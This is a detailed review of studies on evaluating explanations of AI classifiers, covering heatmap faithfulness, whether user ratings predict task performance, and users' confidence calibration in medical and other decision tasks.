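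Kares and colleagues also tested whether people estimated accuracy better for categories where the heatmaps had better metric scores. In two of the three groups, estimates were better for categories with better deletion scores, but people shown guided backpropagation heatmaps made worse estimates for categories with better monotonicity scores. Estimates were also better in two groups for categories where more of the heatmap fell inside a human-drawn box, which is a measure of plausibility. These associations are unreliable because each metric had only 12 values per group, one for each category, and the analysis did not control for other differences between categories.

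### Overlap with a radiologist's marking

Researchers often score medical heatmaps by how well they overlap with an area that a radiologist has marked. This score measures how plausible the heatmap is to an expert, even though it looks objective because a computer calculates it. The standard is still the radiologist's view of where the evidence is.

A 2026 audit from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad shows that even two tests of how plausible experts find heatmaps can rank models differently. According to The New Indian Express, the team examined heatmaps from four vision-language models. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped most with the areas radiologists had marked, but two radiologists who rated the heatmaps directly scored MedGemma's higher. The researchers suggest that a broader heatmap may be more useful to radiologists, who also need to examine the tissue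 around an abnormality to judge the extent of disease.

A Russian news report on the audit, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), says that the radiologists assessed 124 cases. It also reports that in typical cases, the heatmaps located the disease no better than a simple template of where it usually appears. Such a template needs neither the patient's X-ray nor the model, like the imaginary program that colours the main object. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma clearly used the image to locate the disease only in unusual cases.

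The news reports don't include the two radiologists' scores or their level of agreement, and two people are too few to establish what radiologists generally prefer. The comparison with a template is more informative because it shows that a good overlap score can come from general anatomy.

*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) compares heatmaps with the classifier's behavior as well as with radiologists' markings. The researchers covered each X-ray one cell at a time on a 16-by-16 grid and measured the rank correlation between the resulting changes in the classifier's score and the heatmap. They did this for 984 areas that radiologists had marked. One heatmap method agreed with the radiologists more than the other did when the overlap requirement was loose, but it agreed less with the changes in the classifier's score on all three types of network. A researcher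 who chose between the methods by loose overlap would therefore have picked the one that described the classifier less well.

Occlusion is also an imperfect standard, because when either of two spots is enough for the model's prediction, covering one may leave the prediction unchanged. But unlike a radiologist's markings, occlusion measures how the model responds to the image.

A low overlap score is just as ambiguous. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested MedGemma's attention, a set of internal weights that researchers often display as a heatmap, on 637 chest X-rays. On average, 3.7% of the attention fell inside the area marked by a radiologist, compared with 4.8% for randomly placed boxes. The heatmaps may misrepresent the model, or the model may not have relied on the marked area. The second possibility is realistic, as the paper cites companion work in which another model, LLaVA-RAD,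 gave the same answer from the text alone 99.1% of the time. A faithful heatmap for such a model would probably not highlight the disease.

### A faithful explanation that nobody can use

Supporters of user studies can reply that a faithful explanation also fails if nobody can use it. A full list of a network's weights and calculations would be perfectly faithful, but a dermatologist would learn nothing about a mole from it.

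The experiment with jagged lines supports this reply. Even with fully correct explanations, 28 of 51 participants correctly predicted fewer than 16 of the 20 answers. When asked about the AI's rule, 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured areas, not the line underneath. In HIVE, BagNet's heatmaps were part of the model's calculation, but participants still believed more than half of its wrong predictions.

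Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, accept both sides of this dispute. They propose validating three parts of an explanation system separately: the algorithm that produces the numbers, the display, and the way people receive the explanation and interact with it. They would check the algorithm mainly by calculation and the other two parts through studies with people. Researchers would then test the parts in combination, and finally the whole system in the setting where people will use it.

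Researchers could check a heatmap's scores using randomisation and occlusion, then ask dermatologists to compare different ways of drawing the same scores. Schuff and colleagues did something similar with restaurant reviews, showing the same accurate numbers as heatmaps and as bar charts. Because the numbers were the same, they could attribute differences in ratings to the display.

Separate tests could also save work. Sokol and Vogt suggest that researchers could reuse a display they have already tested. They also suggest that models simple enough to understand directly need only user studies, because their explanations are inherently truthful. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against accepting such claims without checking them. For instance, ProtoPNet's matching patches are part of its calculation, but a user who sees two similar wings may assume that the network matched their shape when it responded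 to their colour.

A heatmap's numbers and its appearance can also be hard to separate. Grad-CAM's soft patch comes from its coarse grid, so redrawing it as a sharp outline would suggest precision the method doesn't have. Kares and colleagues compared methods that differed in both numbers and appearance, so their study can't show which gave participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps their small advantage.

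## Whether ratings predict performance

A rating takes seconds to collect, while a performance test needs items with known answers, a comparison group and often hundreds of participants. If people gave their highest ratings to the explanations that helped them most, researchers could skip the test. Supporters of ratings and supporters of performance tests disagree about whether people do this, and several studies have measured both ratings and performance.

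Ratings can predict performance in two senses. A designer choosing between two interfaces needs people to perform better with the one that has the higher average rating. A researcher looking for cases in which an explanation failed needs people to perform better where they gave higher ratings. Ratings can predict performance in one sense but not the other. Suppose skilled participants rate everything highly, and everyone rates the worse interface slightly higher. A participant's ratings would then be a good guide to how well she did, but the averages would favour the wrong interface.

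### Preferring one explanation and catching errors with another

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, compared two styles of explanation on photographs of food. The question for each of 24 plates was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. One style showed four photographs of plates the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong on six of the plates.

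In the first experiment, 183 people did a proxy task called forward simulation, in which they knew the true fat content and used the explanation to predict the AI's answer. In the second, 102 other people made the decision about the food themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, using each style of explanation for 12 plates. The rest saw the AI's answer alone or had no AI.

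| | Example photographs | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred this style | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding about the food: share who preferred this style | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the decision task, most people preferred the ingredient lists, trusted them more and found them more helpful, but they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the photographs. The difference was 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points, and each person saw only three mistakes with each style of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

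With the AI wrong on a quarter of the plates, overall accuracy works out to about 74% with photographs and 73% with lists, so the lists were not clearly worse. If both gaps in the table are real, the lists would give higher overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than one time in six. People seem to have preferred the explanation that made them more likely to follow the AI, and following it does harm only when it is wrong. A hospital might still choose the photographs, because catching errors is the main reason to have a doctor check the AI's answer.

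These are also group averages. About 41 of the 65 people preferred the lists, but the paper doesn't report accuracy by preference, so the people who preferred the lists may not be the ones who missed more mistakes when using them.

People preferred the photographs in the proxy task but the other explanations in the decision task, so the proxy task alone would have predicted the wrong preference. The task may not be the only reason, because the experiments also differed in pay and slightly in the explanations, which stated the AI's answer in the decision task. In a third study, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made people examine the explanations more closely, as the proxy task does. This is plausible, but 11 people are too few to establish it.

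### Ratings of individual explanations

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked whether an individual explanation's rating shows how useful it was. They collected 2,166 predictions in 39 user tests with 32 undergraduates. The models classified short film reviews as positive or negative, and records of individuals by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

Hase and Bansal tested LIME and four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule under which the model's answer will probably stay the same. A prototype explanation shows a similar known example, and a decision-boundary explanation shows small edits that change the answer. The fifth kind combined the other four. Students predicted the models' answers before and after seeing explanations, and rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model answered as it did. The models were wrong on half of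 the items.

| Explanation | Reviews: rating | Reviews: change in accuracy, in points | Records: rating | Records: change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Combined | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

LIME got the highest ratings for both the records and the reviews. It was the only explanation that clearly improved accuracy on the records, but its benefit on the reviews was close to zero. The combined explanation got the second-highest rating for the records but had almost no effect on accuracy. Across the five methods, the correlation between rating and change in accuracy was about 0.5 for each kind of data. This is weak evidence that ratings predict performance, because with only five methods, chance alone would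 produce a correlation at least that strong more than a third of the time.

Hase and Bansal tested this in more detail with the changed-input task. Students rated an explanation of the model's answer to one item, then predicted the model's answer to an edited version of that item. Hase and Bansal then estimated how the chance of a correct prediction changed with the rating. An increase in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points for the reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 points for the records.

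Both ranges include zero, so Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predicted correct answers, though they add that this does not rule out a link. At five points per step, accuracy would be about 15 points higher for explanations rated 6 than for those rated 3, which would be a useful signal. The analysis also counted every correct answer as a success, even when the student would have been right anyway and rated the explanation as useless. This could hide a real link.

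### Explanations that carry no information

If people rate placebo explanations, which tell them nothing useful, as highly as real ones, their ratings don't depend on what the explanations contain. Two 2025 papers by the same three researchers compared placebos with useful explanations. In both, the explanations were sentences written by the researchers, and the purpose was to teach people to solve problems on their own. Neither paper used heatmaps or image classification.

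In *Beyond Satisfaction*, 189 people chose the ages at which fictional Americans should claim their Social Security pensions. They practised on ten cases, then did ten more without help. A useful explanation might be that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. The matching placebo explanation was that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run, which participants could already tell from the correct answer on the screen.

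In the test, people who had practised with useful explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for the placebo group and 2.87 years for those without explanations. They did clearly better than the placebo group. They also earned significantly higher bonuses than the group without explanations, but their average error was not significantly lower.

The two groups that received explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent. An equivalence test showed that their ratings differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). When participants rated how much the explanations had helped them understand, useful explanations scored slightly higher, but the researchers could show neither a difference nor equivalence. Asking people how much an explanation helped may therefore reveal some differences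 that asking how satisfied they were with the agent does not.

Participants who made smaller test errors tended to be more satisfied with the practice session (correlation with error −0.39) and to report more help (−0.32), but satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with error. Participants saw their error after every test answer and gave their ratings at the end, so those who had just done badly had good reason to deny that the practice had prepared them well. Although individuals' ratings reflected their own results, the average ratings of the agents did not indicate which explanations were better.

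In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used chess puzzles to compare placebo explanations with useful ones. Learners in the placebo condition read that a move was "the most advantageous", while those in the useful condition read that it attacked the king and a rook at once. Learners given useful explanations later scored higher on test puzzles, but the three ratings did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

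The chess evidence is weaker. The researchers discarded 163 of 371 attempts at test puzzles because people did not finish, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. This left 70 people. About 30 people in each group answered the questionnaire, so the study would often miss a difference in ratings smaller than 0.7 standard deviations.

Shymanski and colleagues expected people to be more satisfied with placebos than with no explanation, but neither study found this. In the chess study, ratings hardly changed even when there was no explanation. This may be because the questionnaire was insensitive rather than because users were gullible. The researchers also suspect that the explanations annoyed learners, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

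### Where ratings and performance agree

Ratings predicted performance much better in experiments in Dresden. In *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2024), participants saw only the most important 5% of each photograph, with the rest blacked out. The visible area was chosen in one of four ways: by tracking people's eyes as they looked at the photograph, by having people outline the important area, or by using one of two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image.

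In the stricter of two classification experiments, 24 people saw a word such as "lighthouse", then a masked photograph, and decided whether they matched. Mismatched photographs showed something similar, such as a windmill. Afterwards, 32 people from the two experiments rated from 1 to 10 how well each visible area depicted its category. The table gives the error rate in the stricter experiment and the average rating.

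| Source of the visible area | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0%; 9.4 | 6.2%; 7.0 | 12.9%; 7.2 |
| Drawing | 4.2%; 9.7 | 9.0%; 6.8 | 10.4%; 7.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0%; 6.7 | 6.0%; 7.2 | 15.0%; 7.0 |
| XRAI | 7.5%; 8.6 | 16.2%; 4.5 | 19.4%; 5.7 |

Grad-CAM had the most errors and the lowest rating for objects, while XRAI had the most errors and the lowest rating for indoor scenes and landscapes. Across all 12 combinations, the correlation between error rate and rating was −0.79. The ratings alone would have been enough to choose a heatmap method for each kind of photograph.

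Ratings predicted error rates less well across different kinds of photograph. People made more errors on landscapes than on indoor scenes (14.4% compared with 9.4%), but gave the two similar ratings. Ratings also varied less than error rates from one photograph to the next, so a badly placed heatmap on a single photograph may not show up in the ratings.

The ratings also did not predict what the network could recognise. For objects, people rated the gaze and drawing areas nearly the same. When the researchers fed these areas to the network, the correct category was among its top five guesses for 80% of drawing areas but only 35% of gaze areas.

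Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues got mixed results in *Why do These Match?* (2019). Their method, SANE, explains models that judge how well two images match, such as two pieces of clothing or two photographs of animals. It pairs a heatmap with an attribute, such as "golden", that helps explain the match. Participants saw three images, guessed which of two the model scored as the better match for the third, and said whether the explanations had helped.

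| Explanation | Fashion: correct | Fashion: found it helpful | Animals: correct | Animals: found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | – | 42.0% | – |
| Random heatmap | 66.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Heatmap | 56.7% | 100.0% | 53.8% | 87.5% |
| Most likely attribute | 62.5% | 66.7% | 53.1% | 69.2% |
| SANE attribute | 68.9% | 66.7% | 61.3% | 87.5% |
| Random heatmap and SANE attribute | 65.8% | 75.0% | 59.2% | 66.7% |
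| Heatmap and SANE attribute | 70.0% | 55.6% | 52.5% | 62.5% |

With fashion images, everyone who saw heatmaps found them helpful, but these participants did worse than people without an explanation. With animal images, most people found the heatmaps helpful and did better with them. Across the six kinds of explanation, the correlation between accuracy and the share of people who found the explanation helpful was −0.59 for fashion and 0.64 for animals.

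Neither correlation is reliable, because the groups were small. The study had 59 participants across seven versions, or about eight per version, and each answered ten questions. A group that scored 56.7% could have had three, six or nine people, so "100%" may refer to three people. Even with 90 answers in each group, the nine-point drop would have a margin of error of about ±14 points.

Part of the result does favour ratings, because at most 20% of participants found random heatmaps helpful, so they could generally tell that these were useless. A placebo sentence is harder to recognise because it is true and on topic, while a random heatmap often visibly misses the object.

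### What might separate agreement from disagreement

Participants in Dresden gave their ratings just after doing the task, so they knew how hard each kind of visible area was to recognise. This can't be the only reason, because people in the food, pension and chess studies also rated explanations after working with them.

Whether participants know the right answer when they rate an explanation may matter more. The Dresden raters saw the correct label beside each visible area. In the OSP study, where accuracy and ratings also rose together, participants learned the answer before they rated each heatmap. Buçinca and colleagues describe no feedback in their decision task, so participants who made a mistake by following the AI could have kept believing that the ingredient list had helped them.

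Feedback did not solve the problem in the pension study, however, because each participant saw only one kind of explanation. Participants knew how well they had done, but not how well they would have done with the other kind. The Dresden raters had used all four kinds of visible area, so they could compare them.

Model errors are another likely cause. In the food study, the clear difference in accuracy appeared only when the AI was wrong. A convincing explanation makes people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. If people rate explanations by how convincing they are, their ratings can match performance when the model is right but not when it is wrong. The Dresden and OSP participants had no model answer to accept or reject, so this could not happen in their case.

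Whether ratings predict performance probably also depends on how closely the rating question matches the task. Asking how well a visible area depicts a lighthouse is almost the same as asking someone to recognise the lighthouse. "I enjoyed the AI agent", one of the statements in the pension study, has little to do with choosing a retirement age. Hase and Bansal's question was closer to their task, but a student could understand why the model gave one answer and still not know how it would respond to an edited sentence.

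These studies differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can only suggest causes. A direct test would have people rate the same explanations before and after they learn the right answers, using both cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

### Counting studies with clinicians

In a review of medical imaging by Ud Din and colleagues, 51 studies involved clinicians. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 that measured it, and decisions improved in 23 of the 34 that measured them. Safety improved in two of six, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

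Trust improved in 73% of the studies that measured it, and decisions improved in 68% of the studies that measured them, but these percentages do not show whether both improved in the same studies. At least 16 of the 51 studies must have measured both, and the percentages would be possible even if none of them found an improvement in both. Testing whether trust predicts better decisions would require the paired results from each study that measured both.

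Counting studies also gives one with five doctors the same weight as one with a hundred, and a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one. It treats a failure to detect an improvement as evidence that there was none. Suppose explanations helped in all 34 studies, but each study had only a 30% chance of detecting this. About ten would report an improvement, and a reader who counted them would conclude that explanations usually fail. Counting can also make explanations look more helpful than they are if researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results.

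Low power is a concern because the median study had only 10 clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues class studies with fewer than 10 clinicians as having a high risk of bias, and those with 10 to 19 as having at least a moderate risk. By this rule, at least half of the studies have at least a moderate risk. The review also includes studies in which clinicians rated heatmaps without a comparison condition.

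Ud Din and colleagues cautiously distinguish between kinds of explanation. In several studies, examples and named concepts were associated with improvements in both clinicians' opinions and objective measures. Heatmaps and similar methods were more often associated with better opinions, but their relationship with decisions was less clear. This fits the food study, in which example photographs helped people catch mistakes. However, the evidence for each kind of explanation comes from different doctors, tasks and models.

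### Why a less useful explanation might feel better

One possible cause is ease of processing. People tend to judge information more favourably when it is easy to take in, so a tidy explanation may get a high rating whether or not it is useful. But the effort people feel may sometimes be a good clue to how well they are doing. In the Dresden study, people took about 1.3 seconds to respond to the XRAI areas of indoor scenes, compared with about one second for the other three sources, and they also made the most errors on those areas and rated them lowest.

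Buçinca and colleagues suggest that mental effort may explain their results. In the proxy task, people rated the ingredient lists as slightly more demanding than the photographs (2.94 compared with 2.79 out of 5) and liked them less, as expected if people prefer what is easier to process. In the decision task, however, they preferred the lists. The researchers suspect that people followed the AI to avoid the effort of checking the lists, or that they took the effort as a sign of a more competent AI.

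They did not measure mental effort in the decision task, so these suggestions remain untested. The account is also flexible enough to explain a preference for the easier explanation in one task and the harder one in the other. A better test would change how easy an explanation is to read without changing its content. The restaurant-review study by Schuff and colleagues came close, because its heatmaps and bar charts showed the same numbers, but it did not establish that ease caused the difference in ratings.

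Another possible explanation is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. They may feel sure they know how a zip works until they have to describe it step by step. A heatmap could have a similar effect if seeing what it highlights feels like knowing why the model gave its answer.

The best test of this idea is to ask people how well they understand a model, have them use that understanding, and then ask again. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes such an experiment by Chromik and colleagues, in which people who had seen explanations of single decisions rated their own understanding lower after a test, especially if they had no expertise in the subject. In HIVE, participants' ratings also fell after they saw their scores, but disappointment with the scores could have caused the drop.

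The review by Ud Din and colleagues includes a study in which even experts, 27 ophthalmologists, rated their understanding higher than tests showed it to be.

Ratings can still be useful for comparing explanations when people overestimate their understanding. If the ophthalmologists overestimated theirs by the same amount with every interface, their ratings would still rank the interfaces correctly. Overestimation could explain why people prefer a less useful explanation only if it were greater with that explanation than with the better one. The food study did not test this, because it had no separate test of understanding. It recorded how well people felt they understood the AI's answers in the decision task, and found no difference between photographs and lists.

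## What a change in users' confidence shows

Researchers can check a participant's stated confidence against her accuracy. If she says she is 90% sure of each diagnosis, she should be right about nine times in ten. They can't check her rating of 6 out of 7 for a heatmap's clarity in this way, because it is an opinion.

Many studies of explanations report the change in users' confidence without comparing confidence with accuracy. The change is average confidence with the explanation minus average confidence without it. A positive change means that people feel surer of their decisions, but researchers have to compare confidence with accuracy to find out whether people have good reason to feel surer.

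### Comparing confidence with accuracy

The simplest measure is overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Someone who is 80% sure on average and right 70% of the time is overconfident by 10 percentage points. A negative result means underconfidence.

Measuring overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy can miss serious problems because it uses averages. Suppose a doctor is 70% sure of each of her 15 right diagnoses and 90% sure of each of her five wrong ones. Her average confidence is 75%, the same as her accuracy, so her measured overconfidence is zero even though she is more confident in her wrong diagnoses than in her right ones.

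The Brier score compares confidence with the result for each answer separately:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the person's confidence in answer $i$, from 0 to 1, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. A person who always says 50% scores 0.25, no matter how often they are right.

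Researchers can also measure discrimination, which is how much surer people are when they are right than when they are wrong. The doctor above has a discrimination of −20 points. Somebody who is 95% sure when right and 85% sure when wrong has a discrimination of +10 points but may still be badly overconfident.

The three measures are related. If $\bar c$ is average confidence, $a$ is accuracy, $d$ is discrimination and $s^2$ is the variance of the person's confidence, then

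$$B = (\bar c - a)^2 + a(1-a)(1-2d) + s^2$$

The first term is overconfidence squared. The second gets smaller as discrimination improves, and usually as accuracy rises above 50%. The last term is a penalty for varying one's confidence, and varying it helps only if the person is more confident when she is right than when she is wrong.

Measuring overconfidence or calculating a Brier score requires confidence as a probability, but many studies use a five-point scale. A rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't mean 80%, and a person guessing between two categories should be 50% sure, not 0%. Researchers who use such scales can still check whether ratings are higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

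### A worked example

Suppose a participant diagnoses 12 images, first alone and then with the model's answer and a heatmap. On the ten images the model diagnoses correctly, her correct diagnoses rise from seven to nine. On the other two, they fall from one to none because she follows the model. Her confidence rises from 70% to 80% on every image.

| Images | Correct | Overconfidence, in points | Brier score |
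|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (10) | 7 → 9 | 0 → −10 | 0.21 → 0.10 |
| Model wrong (2) | 1 → 0 | 20 → 80 | 0.29 → 0.64 |
| All 12 | 8 → 9 | 3.3 → 5.0 | 0.223 → 0.190 |

In the bottom row, she gets one more diagnosis right, her overconfidence hardly changes and her Brier score improves, but she is now 80% sure of wrong diagnoses on the two images the model gets wrong. The overall results look reassuring because these images make up only a sixth of the total and her underconfidence on the other ten offsets most of her overconfidence on these two.

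Her discrimination is zero both times, because she is equally sure of every answer. If she instead ends up 88% sure of her nine right diagnoses and 56% sure of her three wrong ones, her average confidence is still 80% and her overconfidence is still five points, but her Brier score is 0.089 instead of 0.190. These two outcomes would look the same in a study that reported only the rise in average confidence from 70% to 80%.

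### Lay people and four interfaces

The example has the same numbers of images and model errors as a large experiment on skin lesions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from nevi in 12 photographs each. They chose the photographs so that the model was right on ten and wrong on two for every participant, close to its real accuracy.

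Each participant used one of four interfaces. One showed only the prediction, and the others added a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images with the same label as the prediction, or a written explanation.

GPT-4V, a separate model that can process both images and text, wrote the explanations. It was given the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis and asked to justify that diagnosis. It had no information about how the classifier had reached it, so the explanations could be plausible, but there was no reason to expect them to be faithful.

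The experiment also compared two decision orders. In the human-first order, participants worked in two steps and reported their confidence at each. In the AI-first order, they saw the AI's answer immediately, then reconsidered their diagnosis after the answer had disappeared.

Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help, mostly because people recognised more of the nevi. The table shows the percentage-point change for each interface.

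| Interface | All images | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The interfaces that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. This suggests the explanations made people more likely to follow the model without making them better at judging it. The overall differences between interfaces were not significant. In a follow-up test, written explanations lowered accuracy significantly more than showing the prediction alone did when the model was wrong (p = 0.035), but this was one of many tests.

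The figures in the table imply that, if people behaved the same way with a less accurate model, written explanations would lead to higher overall accuracy than the prediction alone whenever the model was right more than about 58% of the time. The interface that misled people most would therefore usually look better in a study that reported only overall accuracy.

Lay people's confidence rose by 1.5% on average. The preprint also gives an estimate of 1.8%, but the middle of the range given with it, 1.0% to 1.9%, is close to 1.5%. Accuracy rose by 6.1 points, so if both figures are on the same percentage scale, people did not become more overconfident on average.

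As in the worked example, the average shows little about the images the model got wrong. Accuracy on those images fell by 15 to 21 points, so confidence would have had to fall by as much to match. Xu and colleagues report that written explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the model was wrong. Zewe's MIT account of the published study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that people were more confident about their wrong answers when they had written explanations.

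The quality of the text made less difference than one might hope. Three dermatologists scored the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the model was right but the explanation was poor, written explanations still raised accuracy by about 12 points more than heatmaps and nine points more than similar images. In one case, the model mislabelled an unusual nevus as a melanoma, and the written explanation was that one half of the mark did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, so a lay reader had little reason to doubt the explanation.

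### Primary care physicians

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task: typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 cases, without a list of options. Most cases came from four conditions, including Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma, and the rest came from 30 other common conditions.

The AI was right on about 79% of the cases because of how the researchers selected them. In ordinary testing, its balanced accuracy, which weights the four main conditions equally, was only 48%. The AI was therefore more reliable for the physicians in the study than it would usually be.

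Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by 21.5 points on average. The prediction alone gave the largest gain, 25.8 points, and written explanations gave the smallest, 17.7 points. Confidence, however, rose significantly only with Grad-CAM (2.8 points) and written explanations (3.5 points).

These results don't establish that explanations made the physicians more confident without making them more accurate. Accuracy with written explanations was not significantly different from accuracy with the prediction alone, and the range for the difference was from 21 points worse to four points better. The confidence results don't show a difference between interfaces either. Confidence rose 2.8 points with Grad-CAM, with a margin of error of 2.3. A rise of 2.0 points with the same margin would not be significant, even though it would hardly differ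 from 2.8.

A 3.5-point rise in confidence also does not look excessive next to an accuracy gain of 17.7 points. More surprisingly, physicians who saw only the prediction did not become significantly more confident, even though their diagnoses were right far more often than before. They may not have realised how much the AI was helping them.

Xu and colleagues found better calibration with written explanations. The correlation between physicians' confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with them, compared with 0.08 without AI. The p-value for the first figure implies only about 26 data points, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.74. A correlation also doesn't measure constant overconfidence or underconfidence, because it would be the same if every physician were 30 points more confident.

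When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. If a physician replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, her accuracy stays the same. The switch can still do harm if she was unsure of the first diagnosis and is sure of the second, because she is less likely to ask for a test or a colleague's opinion. Users' confidence when the model is wrong is therefore especially informative on hard tasks.

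The researchers also tested 320 medical students on the same task, and the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This supports the idea that experience protects people from deferring to the AI. However, the study counts people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right, which includes anyone who didn't know the answers to the cases the AI got wrong. Students would be more likely than physicians to be counted as deferential even if they ignored the AI.

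Seeing the AI's answer first made no clear difference to accuracy after both rounds, for lay people or physicians. It raised the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 percentage points, which was not significant, and raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 points among those given written explanations. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The advice is sensible, but these results are only modest evidence for it.

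All the figures above come from the December 2025 preprint. The article appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 under a different title. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21% for lay people with written explanations. These figures match the preprint. According to Zewe, the published study also found that clinicians did best with the prediction alone and gained least from written explanations.

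### More confidence without clearly better decisions

An earlier melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues is better known for its result on confidence. In it, 116 clinicians diagnosed magnified images of skin lesions, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and an explanation. The explanation named features of the lesion and outlined where they were, so it contained much more than a heatmap.

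Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for melanomas and for nevi) rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the AI's prediction. It was 73.2% when the explanation was added, which was not a significant further gain. From the second phase (prediction only) to the third (prediction and explanation), confidence rose by 12.25% and trust in the AI's decisions by 17.52%.

These percentages make the changes sound larger than they were. Going by the published averages, confidence rose from about 7.52 points to 7.78, or 3.5%. The reported figures differ probably because the researchers calculated a percentage change for each image and then averaged the changes. If a doctor's confidence goes from 4 to 8 on one image and from 8 to 4 on another, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, even though her average confidence is the same as before.

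The explanations also raised the clinicians' confidence by similar amounts when the AI was certain of its answer (0.28 points) and when it was not (0.22 points), even though the screen in the third phase showed how certain it was. The clinicians agreed with 63% of the AI's wrong answers in the second phase and 67.9% in the third, but this difference was not significant.

The rise in confidence may have been partly justified. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a later study with 76 dermatologists, explanations raised balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%. The earlier study's result is compatible with this gain, because its p-value implies that the effect of explanations on accuracy was between one point worse and about three points better.

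*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the prediction and the explanation more finely. In the study, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles, which were patterns with one panel missing. They answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing either a written explanation or an occlusion heatmap.

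| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With an explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy by almost 13 points but had no clear effect on their confidence. Their confidence rose significantly when they saw the explanation, even though it did not significantly improve their accuracy.

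However, the rise in confidence was small, and the pattern across the three stages varied much more between students for confidence than for accuracy (a Kendall's W of 0.13 compared with 0.70). Cohen and colleagues also split 206 answers by whether the AI was right. When it was wrong, the students got 33.7% right both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a difference of three answers. The explanations did not help the students find the AI's mistakes, but there is no sign that they made things worse.

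In one common use of AI, researchers can't tell whether a rise in confidence is justified. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 people to label news articles as left, centre or right. Participants gave their answer and confidence before and after seeing GPT-4's label with a brief or detailed explanation. Their confidence rose significantly whether or not GPT-4's label matched the reference label. The odds of participants changing their answer were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones.

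The reference labels described the publisher rather than the individual article. A left-leaning newspaper can print a neutral report, so someone who disagrees with the label may still be right. The study shows that AI assistance can make people more confident in a matter of judgment, but it can't show that they became overconfident.

### Confidence that moves with the AI's accuracy

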